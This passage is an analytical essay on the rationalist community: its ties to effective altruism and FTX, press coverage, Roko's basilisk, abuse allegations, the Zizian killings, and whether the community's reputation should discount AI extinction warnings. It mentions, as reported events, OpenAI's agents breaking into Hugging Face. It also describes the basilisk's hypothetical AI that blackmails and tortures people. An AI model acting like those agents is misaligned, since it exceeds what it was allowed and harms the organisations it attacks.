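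Effective altruism and LessWrong did overlap, though the overlap had been shrinking. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, and by 2020 the figure was 8.2%. Among LessWrong users in 2016, about 22% called themselves effective altruists. If Bankman-Fried's conduct reflects badly on effective altruism, it reflects less directly on LessWrong, because most effective altruists by then had not come to the movement through the forum.

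Lightcone, which runs the forum, was more directly connected because it had accepted money from FTX. When FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover the money, the *Guardian* ran a story in June 2024 under a headline that began "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". The headline linked the fraud to the older charge about race, and anyone who read only the headline would have learned nothing about AI or LessWrong. Taking a donation doesn't make a charity responsible for how the donor got rich. Still, headlines like this probably did more than any argument about ethics to make some of FTX's disgrace affect the rationalists' reputation.

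### Coverage as AI advanced

Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis in spring 2023, is about people who left rationalism for post-rationalism in search of the meaning and ritual they had lacked. Burton used "rationalist" for a culture with the "distinctly liberal optimism" of Silicon Valley, whose members believe that clever people with the right mental tools can save the world. A year later, Han used the word for a style of writing that had gone stale, and concluded that the community was becoming more like "a fandom" than a cult. Han dealt with AI in one dry sentence, observing that early rationalists had seemed "very, very concerned" about it. Neither writer's argument depended on whether the concern was justified.

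Several critics of Silicon Valley published books in 2025 that engage with the argument about AI risk and reject it. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker treats fear of superintelligence, along with plans to colonise space, as a fantasy that serves technology billionaires. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that people who predict doom and people who promise paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do. Émile Torres, who had promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it, went further in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, writing of an "apocalypse cult". Former insiders like Torres know the people and the texts well, but they also have an interest in justifying their decision to leave.

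Metz returned to the subject on 4 August 2025 with an article on Lighthaven and the winter solstice, headlined "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". He quoted Greg Epstein, a scholar of religion, on how close the group came to being a cult. ZMD (2025), in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, told Metz that he was pushing the comparison with religion far too hard for a news article. Brennan had already given such comparisons a more relaxed answer, saying that there is nothing sinister about having a religion if working together for a better world is enough to make one.

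*NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), on the local news site SFist, described Metz's article as so gentle that someone might have done the rationalists a favour. It was comparing the article with the rest of that year's coverage, which included Mathew Ingram's *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?* (2025), about a violent splinter group called the Zizians, whom Metz hadn't mentioned. Whether readers found Metz's article hostile evidently depended on what they had already read.

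Journalists have treated AI itself more seriously as it has improved. In 2012 Tiku could joke about 3D cinemas, while by 2025 Metz was writing about people who had directed hundreds of millions of dollars and influenced the most important companies in the field. But suspicion of the community hasn't faded in the same way, and its growing influence has given reporters more reason to be suspicious. Publication date also explains only part of the difference between pieces. Chivers took the argument about AI risk seriously in 2019, when few people had used a chatbot capable enough to cause concern, and some writers are still dismissive now.

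The journalist Jesse Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, a September 2026 guide for general readers, covers the danger before the rationalists. Most of the opening is about recent events, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Singal calls Yudkowsky the "godfather" of the doomers and describes the rationalist movement as "distinct but overlapping", a distinction that many earlier writers missed. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. He says he is "pretty worried" and doesn't know what the right policies are.

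Singal uses the term "the Weirdo Argument" for the idea that people can ignore warnings about AI because those who make them are odd. He concedes the oddness, including the polyamory and the sex parties, but says it doesn't matter. His main example is a *New York Times* column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who had cited a LessWrong article in a 2024 *New Yorker* piece about AI. Newport argued that some AI leaders speak in apocalyptic terms because that is "how Rationalists always think about A.I." and not because they have seen evidence that others haven't. He contrasted them with the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that hardly anyone has a stronger motive than Huang to keep people calm.

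Newport's argument is stronger than Singal's name for it suggests. If a rationalist would have sounded the alarm whatever happened, you learn very little from hearing it. But the argument applies only to people's tone of voice, so it can't be used to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face, which the company itself had to point out to OpenAI.

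## Reports of harm and the charge that the community is a cult

The most serious charges against the rationalists concern injuries and deaths. Most are still public allegations, though in a few cases the organisation responsible has admitted a mistake. Courts have established little because the most important criminal cases haven't reached trial. The accused also had very different ties to LessWrong. Yudkowsky was running the forum when he banned discussion of Roko's basilisk, whereas the group called the Zizians had fallen out with the community three years before the first death.

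### Roko's basilisk

Roko's post of 23 July 2010 described a future AI that could blackmail people without communicating with them, because they could work out the threat for themselves. The AI would be benevolent, and since people suffer and die every day until it exists, it would prefer to have existed sooner. If people in the past expected it to punish anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it, some of them would help. It would therefore have a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes them, if necessary by torturing simulated copies of people who have died. Punishing someone who had never thought of the AI would achieve nothing, since that person couldn't have responded to the threat, so the argument implies that reading the post puts the reader in danger.

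Roko relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how two agents who can predict each other's reasoning might cooperate without communicating. Yudkowsky rejected Roko's conclusion. He argued that a friendly AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, because people would already have helped or failed to help by the time it existed. He also argued that this kind of blackmail requires the victim to know far more about the future AI than any human does.

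He nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want other users to suffer the same way. He also worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, which would have been an information hazard, Nick Bostrom's term for true information that can do harm if it spreads. Both reasons make sense, but outsiders saw him suppressing an argument he said was wrong, and it was easy to suspect he half believed it.

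Few people seem to have been badly frightened. Gwern Branwen complained that everyone claimed to know how the basilisk affected its victims without knowing any victims. In the 2016 LessWrong census, roughly 1,600 people answered a question about whether the basilisk had made them anxious. About 9% said it had, another 12% said it had but only because they worried about everything, and 79% said it had not. The first group comes to about 140 people, more than members' jokes about the subject would suggest. However, the question didn't distinguish mild anxiety from severe distress, and anyone who had left the forum because of the idea was unlikely to take the census.

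The community is undoubtedly connected to this case. A member used the founder's theory in a post on the main forum, and the founder decided what to do about the post.

### Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study psychology and use it to improve the world. Staff in the Bay Area spent long sessions examining one another's minds, and many lived together. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a member in the group's last years, published an account of how her time there had affected her. She said that the people who led the sessions had power over the colleagues whose fears they were exploring, and that some staff came to believe others could harm them with hostile mental forces. She described symptoms of trauma that lasted long after the group broke up in 2019. Anders replied with a letter of sympathy, and Leverage held its own inquiry. In doing so, Leverage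 acknowledged that some people had been hurt, but no independent body has investigated how or by whom.

Within days Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote on LessWrong that her time around MIRI and CFAR had been similar in several ways to life at Leverage. She had been hospitalised with a psychotic episode in 2017, and thought that secrecy about research and constant talk of catastrophe had contributed to it. Many commenters rejected the comparison. Some blamed a circle of friends outside MIRI and CFAR.

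Taylor's account is good evidence of the pressure she felt, but weaker evidence of what caused her illness. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when most people join the community, so some members would fall ill whatever MIRI did. MIRI could still have contributed to her illness, because stress can bring on an episode in someone already vulnerable.

CFAR has said more about its own role. It warns people with a history of mania or psychosis that a workshop could be risky for them. In the story of Bob, the man who burned out twice, Salamon admits poor judgement about a method. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a long critical essay, mentions workshops that former participants call coercive, which is a much more serious charge.

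MIRI and CFAR were central institutions of the rationalist community, so any failure of theirs counts as a failure of the community. Leverage was a separate organisation with its own theory of the mind. Its staff knew many rationalists and went to some of the same events, but neither MIRI nor CFAR controlled it.

### Allegations of sexual misconduct

The best-known report is Ellen Huet's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in 2023, after FTX collapsed. It opens with Sonia Joseph, who read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and moved to the Bay Area to work in AI research after graduating in 2019. The community had looked huge online, but in person she found a small group who worked together, invested in one another's companies, shared houses and often dated one another, which she found freeing at first.

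Huet also reported several women's allegations of sexual harassment or abuse. Some of the women said people around them had played it down. These are allegations made to a magazine reporter, not findings by a court. But the named women had little to gain by speaking, and the setting Joseph described could plausibly have kept others quiet, because a woman who accused a man there might be accusing her housemate's boyfriend or the person deciding on her next grant.

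In 2018, CFAR published an account of its mistakes in dealing with a man whose former partners had accused him of abuse, and barred him from its events. It had let him stay involved after complaints reached people it trusted to handle them. This is the clearest institutional failure on record in the community, because CFAR itself described it.

When Bloomberg's article appeared, defenders pointed out that organisers had already excluded some of the accused men. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that nobody ever acted, but it does not address any harm done while the organisers were deciding. Some of the accused were better described as effective altruists or people in the AI industry, who went to the same parties as rationalists. For some of the allegations, the documented link to rationalism may be no more than acquaintance.

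### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz. LaSota had moved to the Bay Area to help reduce the risk from AI and had attended CFAR programmes. She later accused CFAR and MIRI of covering up sexual misconduct and mistreating transgender women. No court has upheld those accusations. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing masks and black robes, used vehicles to block the exit from a CFAR alumni gathering in Sonoma County, and police arrested all four.

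Her beliefs drew on the community's. According to the *New York Times* in 2025, she wrote on her blog that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's threat is nearly the reverse, since it falls on people who don't help, but both involve a future machine taking revenge for what people did in the past. The Associated Press's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the members as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI.

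The Associated Press links the group to six deaths, including those of two members. In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, and one member of the group died in the struggle. On New Year's Eve, Michelle Zajko's parents were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home. Lind, by then 82, was killed on 17 January 2025. Three days later, David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, pulled over a car on a Vermont motorway, and he and a passenger, Felix Bauckholt, died in the shoot-out that followed.

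| Case | Defendants | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Two members | Awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Murder of Zajko's parents, 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies it |
| Murder of Lind, 2025 | One member | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Murder of Maland, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
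| Trespass, gun and drug charges in Maryland, 2025 | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Cases against LaSota and Blank suspended |
| False statement to a Vermont gun dealer | Michelle Zajko | Charged; little movement by February 2026 |
| Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal) | LaSota | Pleaded not guilty; in custody in November 2026 |

A year after Maland's death, seven Zizians were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Most developments since then have been in the cases of Zajko, Youngblut and LaSota.

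The Pennsylvania case is circumstantial. In WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, the district attorney concedes, "We don't have a smoking gun." Investigators matched shell casings from the house to casings in Zajko's back garden in Vermont. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded one of two visitors saying "Mom", and Zajko was her parents' only child. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) adds that her phone stayed in Vermont that night, and that investigators found a list of mistakes, such as failing to pick up the casings. The list will be strong evidence if a jury accepts that she wrote it about the murders. Prosecutors say she was in the house, but they don't claim to know who fired or who was with her. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports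 that she wrote "I didn't murder my parents" in an open letter. In June the two states hadn't yet agreed on sending her to Pennsylvania.

Prosecutors in Vermont say that Youngblut got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning. Her lawyers dispute how the stop came about. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes their claim that the agents, who had cited an expired visa, already knew that Bauckholt's was valid and decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". Even if true, this would not establish who shot first. In *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, Keays (2026) reported that a hearing in the case on 28 September was the first in more than a year, that prosecutors were still handing over evidence, and that the judge had set another hearing for 23 November.

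Moise (2026) points out in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that LaSota is not charged over any of the killings. The federal gun charge carries at most 15 years in prison. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself. The latest court news comes from Andy Ngo, whose articles are openly hostile to the group. He reports in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* that the judge refused on 24 November to release her before trial, calling her a danger and a flight risk. His earlier article, *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, says that Maryland suspended its own case against her in August and that Blank is out on bond. It also puts the number of deaths at eight, while the Associated Press puts it at six.

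LaSota's past membership and the ideas she shared with rationalists are well documented, but there is little documented evidence that any rationalist institution helped the group or knew what its members were planning. The dead were a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania, a border agent and two members of the group, none of whom was involved in building AI.

### Whether "cult" is the right word

Most scholars of religion avoid the word "cult" because it is pejorative in ordinary speech, and they usually say "new religious movement" instead. Writers who do use "cult" tend to define it by how a group treats its members. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's criteria were a leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by those at the top. The sociologist Janja Lalich studied closed groups in which leaving becomes almost unthinkable. Their work suggests five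 things to check: whether one person has final authority, whether members can leave, whether they are cut off from outsiders, whether they suffer for disagreeing, and whether the leaders exploit them.

The wider community fits these criteria for a cult poorly. Yudkowsky has great prestige but no power to give members orders, and commenters have told him he was wrong under his own essays since before LessWrong existed. Most census respondents have never been to a LessWrong meetup, so they can leave simply by no longer visiting the site. They mostly hold ordinary jobs among people who have never heard of the Sequences. The basilisk ban did restrict what people could discuss, but members openly criticise Yudkowsky, Lightcone and CFAR and continue to post. The allegations of exploitation concern particular men and particular staff, and nobody has described a system by which a leader lives off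 the members.

Berkeley is a harder case because members' work, homes and friendships overlap so much there. No one stops members from leaving, but those who leave may lose all three at once. That risk can keep people in the group even when no one is trying to hold them, and it gives them a reason to stay silent about bad treatment.

Leverage fits more of the criteria. Anders led it, colleagues learned one another's secrets in the sessions, and Curzi said that when the group broke up, staff came under pressure to agree on what to tell outsiders. This judgement relies heavily on her account, and other former staff remember Leverage more warmly.

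The Zizians were clearly isolated. A landowner found LaSota, Zajko and Blank living in box trucks at the end of a dirt road, and Zajko had broken with her parents. The police call LaSota the apparent leader, but it is less clear whether she controlled the others. In court in January 2026, LaSota objected to any attempt to protect her from her co-defendants, and the other two immediately said the same. They might have done so as devoted followers or as friends who believe that the state is persecuting all three of them. If the cases go to trial, witnesses may settle how much influence the others had over the group's decisions.

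Greg Epstein, whom Metz quoted in his 2025 article on Lighthaven, made a different argument, that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to set aside common sense about present problems and focus on a fantastical future. The winter solstice ceremony in Berkeley gives his argument some support. Duncan describes nearly five hundred people at the December 2025 ceremony, with a choir of 28. At the darkest point, the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told them, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold has described his role in the community as that of a "village priest".

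A ceremony like this makes the community look religious, but churches, synagogues and humanist societies hold ceremonies too, and few people call them cults for it. Epstein's point about the future holds only if the danger from AI is fantastical. If the danger is real, paying attention to it is common sense, so his description can't help anyone find out whether it is real. Even Duncan, who thinks the community's history should count against it, says its people are a social scene and not a secret society.

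In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), written before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky argued that ordinary group psychology pulls any cause, even a good one, towards cultishness, and that only constant effort prevents it. On that view, the useful question is how hard a group resists this pull.

Ozy Brennan's 2025 Asterisk essay, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, draws on interviews with people who had been in or near dysfunctional groups. Brennan thinks the Sequences wrongly led readers to believe they could learn an art of thinking good enough to fix their lives and help save the world. Some readers came to Berkeley looking for that art, found people with ordinary problems, and were vulnerable to anyone who claimed to know what was missing. The dysfunctional groups also spent much of their time on members' psychology and their own quarrels. A group searching its members for hidden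 mental damage can always find more, without the quick evidence of error that comes from writing software or running a conference. Brennan advises people to keep jobs and friends outside the community.

Brennan's essay partly blames the community's founding texts, even though Brennan is a member and might prefer to blame only small groups. The essay's explanation also fits Leverage well. It fits the Zizians less completely, since people can be isolated and obsessed with psychology for years without anyone dying.

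### From fear of extinction to harm

Critics often suggest that the warning about AI itself makes people dangerous. They argue that a person who expects extinction soon will think almost any act that might prevent it is worthwhile. Training in rationality, they say, makes the person confident enough to act on an unusual argument when others would hesitate. And if everyone they know thinks the same way, nobody will tell them to stop, and they would lose their home and friends if they left.

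With eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Someone who reasons only in this way could justify lying, stealing or worse, but only if they know the act will help. If it's just as likely to raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected benefit is zero, while the victim's loss is certain. Hardly anyone can tell which way a small act will push the future, so this reasoning justifies much less than it seems to when people are overconfident about the effects of their actions.

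Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He wrote that people are built to find noble reasons for doing what benefits them, and should therefore keep to moral rules even when they calculate that an exception would be for the best. The warning was in the community's founding texts and LaSota could easily have read it, but a community can't guarantee that its most extreme readers will take the cautious essays as seriously as the alarming ones.

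Salamon, who has watched the community's dynamics closely, accepts part of the criticism. She told the *New York Times* in 2025 that the view that AI will bring either utopia or death for everyone is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

The cases best support the last part of the mechanism, since shared homes, jobs and lovers appear in the accounts from Leverage, in Bloomberg's reporting and, in an extreme form, among the Zizians. Fear of extinction appears much less consistently. It mattered in Taylor's account and in Salamon's story of the man who burned out, but Leverage was mainly interested in psychology, and sexual harassment in a small social scene can be explained without beliefs about AI. The killings followed a quarrel with a landlord, a family rift and a traffic stop. Thousands of people think AI may kill everyone and have never hurt anybody, although the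 attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026 revived the worry that someone with this belief might turn to violence.

Nobody knows whether rationalists come to harm, or do harm, more often than comparable people. If prosecutors are right, members of the group committed four murders between 2022 and 2025. That would be 10 murders per 100,000 people a year if there were 10,000 rationalists, about twice the recent American rate, but only 2 if there were 50,000, well below the American rate. The number of rationalists is a guess, and it's unclear whether to count people who had been enemies of the community since 2019. The rate also means very little because all four killings allegedly involve one small group, which makes them closer to one event than to four.

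The reports of psychosis have the same problem. Roughly 27 in 100,000 people in the general population develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would have two or three new cases a year, and probably more if its members were mostly in their twenties. But a Berkeley circle of 300 people would have only about one case every twelve years, so several cases there within a few years would be a reason to look for a cause. To find out whether the rate is unusual, researchers would have to count both the people in such circles and those who fell ill, then do the same for graduate students, start-up employees or members of a demanding church. To study sexual misconduct, they could ask current and former members of all these groups the same questions in confidence.

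## How the association affects whether warnings about AI are believed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and since that summer at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns most of its abilities from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

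Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't accuse either of faking it. Researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and he didn't think private companies should make that choice alone.

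Other insiders backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, as The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports. Coxon had quit two months before his equity was due to vest, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting his employer's product for money.

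Reporters soon found a link to the rationalists. The Hindustan Times article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, studied mathematics at Cambridge, and then joined a small community of London rationalists who wanted to remake the British government. He lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and event venue for people interested in technology and politics. He says he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism. He accepts the label "doomer" if it means someone who thinks people will die unless they change course.

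The practices Coxon rejects concern sex and food. Rejecting them may make him more appealing to some listeners, but it doesn't make his opinion about AI more independent of the movement.

### Whether the resignation was coordinated

Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly spread his statements, and some of the non-profits involved have funders connected to effective altruism. People who want AI to develop faster saw this as a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

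Ben Goertzel, once the Singularity Institute's director of research, makes the fullest version of this charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was a doomer long before he worked on AI, joined AI companies to change them from inside, and then chose when to act. Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021, and the house had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he allegedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation that later stopped funding the rationalist community, though Goertzel admits the exact figure is "online gossip". The careers service 80,000 Hours had advised people for years to take jobs at AI companies.

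Most of this shows only that Coxon was sympathetic to these ideas before he went to OpenAI. It usefully corrects the story that he was an innocent programmer who suddenly became alarmed by his work, but it doesn't show that anyone sent him. A friend had urged him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous, and he stayed. A colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety. It would also be strange for an infiltrator who wanted to slow AI down to spend three years making the models more capable. Most campaigners get help with publicity, and this has little bearing on whether they mean what they say.

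Coxon's history affects how much others should learn from his resignation. If someone with no previous interest in AI risk had joined a laboratory and come out terrified, he would probably have seen something alarming there. Coxon had been exposed to the fear since school, so his warning is weaker evidence than that person's would be. It is still worth something, because some of his views changed at work. He no longer assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI if they ever needed to, and the models' progress in mathematics was much faster than he had expected.

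### How lawmakers responded

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, but the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A week after the resignation, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on the two senators' AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol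 Hill* (2026).

House leaders showed much less urgency, with four sitting days left before the election. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker objected to the prediction and didn't mention rationalists, so a professor with no connection to LessWrong would presumably have got the same response to the same forecast.

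Being a rationalist evidently didn't stop people from being listened to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent rationalist, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's book convinced Casar of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had become known through LessWrong, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. Mowshowitz quotes an enthusiastic observer who thought most of the senators understood why a system that helps design its successors might become harder to control. Mowshowitz and the observer both wanted the hearing to go well, so their description may be generous.

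Coxon's warning was very well timed, so the response to it doesn't show that the association does no harm. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Noah Smith lists several earlier resignations, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024, and isn't sure why Coxon's drew so much more attention. He suggests the attack on Hugging Face, a recent AI breakthrough in mathematics, and the general improvement of the technology as possible reasons. Kokotajlo had a rationalist past and Hinton didn't, but neither drew a response on this scale, so events seem to have mattered more than the messenger's associations. Coxon was also almost unknown, so most people read his warning before they read about Newspeak House.

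Coxon's job at Anthropic probably helped too. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the coverage hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from because people assumed that those who make a technology know best. If that's right, the job gave Coxon more credibility than his years among rationalists took away.

### Doubt based on who gives the warning

In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* (2026), the site's founder Josh Marshall admits that he isn't qualified to judge the dangers of AI for himself. He notes that many of the people predicting extinction come from effective altruism, rationalism or longtermism, which he shortens to "ERL". He considers at least the popular versions of these philosophies a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and their prominence in this group gives him "a lot of pause".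 But he immediately adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

Non-experts who can't check an argument have to rely on other people's judgement, so it is reasonable for them to ask what else those people believe. In an aside for Talking Points Memo, Marshall wonders how the rationalist community got exclusive rights to the word "rationalism", given that Descartes had it first. Members had worried for years that outsiders would hear the name as a boast. It did irritate Marshall, though his serious objection is to the community's ideas.

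Other writers have been less careful to separate whether the subculture is absurd from whether the technology is safe. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* uses Roko's basilisk to introduce Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, and calls the warnings laughable when applied to existing chatbots. Hubinger would partly agree, since he thinks current models pose a fairly low risk, but he is worried about their successors.

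The Hinternet's essay *Consciousness Still Matters* is more interesting because its writer admits to the same prejudice but argues the point anyway. The writer can't forget that Yudkowsky and Soares come from the community that produced the basilisk. The essay's objection, though, is that their predictions only make sense if AI systems become conscious and really want things. Yudkowsky and Soares think it doesn't matter whether a chess program "wants" to win. The chess example seems to favour them, because the program beats people whether or not it has desires. But readers can assess the objection without knowing anything about the rationalist community in Berkeley.

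In September 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people at AI companies don't take Yudkowsky and Soares very seriously, partly because of what he called their "sex cult" and their "high horse". He also called Yudkowsky one of the most powerful philosophers of the century, and said he had to suppress an "immune reaction" to listen to him. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, quotes the exchange and concludes that such people shouldn't make policy. The title is an insult and doesn't describe the many researchers who have never been to Berkeley. Still, roon's posts are unusually direct evidence that the community's reputation puts off at least one well-informed listener.

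Opponents can do much the same thing with other labels. *The doomer delusion* (2026), a conservative column published in The Blaze before Coxon's resignation, attacks "doomers" as people who have adopted an identity, and compares their politics to a Molotov cocktail through Sam Altman's window. The attack doesn't depend on the word "rationalist", and critics would probably have used "doomer" even if the community had found a humbler name years ago.

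### The argument for discounting

People who discount warnings about AI because of their source assume that the prominent people giving them belong to a single subculture and that its judgement is unreliable.

The claim about a single subculture is partly true. It fits Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo, and to some extent Coxon. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so his support for Coxon doesn't come from outside the subculture. But the claim doesn't fit Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. Both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 100 professors of AI also signed it.

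Some people are hard to place on either side. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira interviewed Alex Turner, who left DeepMind over a military contract. Turner came up through the rationalist community and was once one of LessWrong's most highly rated users. He has since left the site, disagrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal, and thinks research on controlling AI is going better than expected. He still puts the chance of doom at 25%. LessWrong may well have influenced that estimate, but Turner has shown that he can reject the community's conclusions when he thinks they are wrong.

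Marshall observes in another article for Talking Points Memo that people from these movements are everywhere among those building AI as well as among those warning about it. This makes it hard to treat the subculture simply as a group of warners. A critic who thinks the subculture has terrible judgement should therefore worry about who is building the technology.

How reliable the rationalist community's judgement is depends on the subject. Duncan argues that the community's history matters now that its alumni are asking for public trust on AI. He is right if they are asking for power, because people who want to audit companies or write the rules should expect questions about how their own institutions handled complaints and money. But their living arrangements are very weak evidence of how good their next forecast will be. The best guide is how well they have predicted AI before, and that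 record is mixed.

How much weight rationalists' warnings deserve also depends on the kind of mistake they tend to make. When forecasters err in both directions, listeners can still learn something by averaging several forecasts. But if rationalists always sound apocalyptic about AI, as Cal Newport complained, their warnings should not change a listener's estimate of the risk.

Even then, as Marshall concedes, the listener doesn't end up thinking AI is safe. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then ignored the rationalists completely would still put it at 10%. To go lower, they would need to believe that rationalists are more likely to warn about AI when it is safe than when it is dangerous, which hardly anyone thinks.

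### How many warnings there are

The strongest argument for discounting warnings about AI is that they may not be independent. Three people who give the same warning may all have got it from the same source, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, which is odds of 1:9. Each warner is twice as likely to speak up if the danger is real as if it isn't, so one warning doubles the odds. If three warners reached their views independently, the odds double three times, to 8:9:

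P = 8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

If the second and third are only repeating the first, the odds double once, to 2:9:

P = 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

Most real cases fall in between. If the second and third warners share many sources with the first but have also done some of their own thinking, each of their warnings might multiply the odds by 1.25. Together, the three warnings then multiply the odds by 2 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 3.1, which gives a probability of about 26%. A listener who treats related warnings as independent can therefore easily become far too frightened, even if every warner is honest and fairly reliable.

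Cruz may have been counting this way when he said that Coxon's thread reminded him of a conversation in which Elon Musk put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–20%. But Gyges documents that Musk and Yudkowsky both attended two conferences in 2015 where AI risk was discussed, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in general AI. Musk and several heads of AI companies could have formed their views independently of Yudkowsky, but it would be unwise to assume that they did.

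Hinton and Bengio are better sources of independent evidence because they probably wouldn't make all the same mistakes as Yudkowsky. They spent decades in mainstream machine learning and had professional reasons to think well of it. Their opinions come largely from working on neural networks, while his came from reasoning about ideal agents before today's AI systems existed. They have heard his arguments, but a competent person who checks an argument adds some evidence of their own.

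Hinton and Bengio are less independent of each other, since they have long been close colleagues. Quoting only these two is also selective, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has long dismissed fears of extinction. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, he called it "not unreasonable". His endorsement is weaker evidence than an estimate he had produced before hearing that figure would be.

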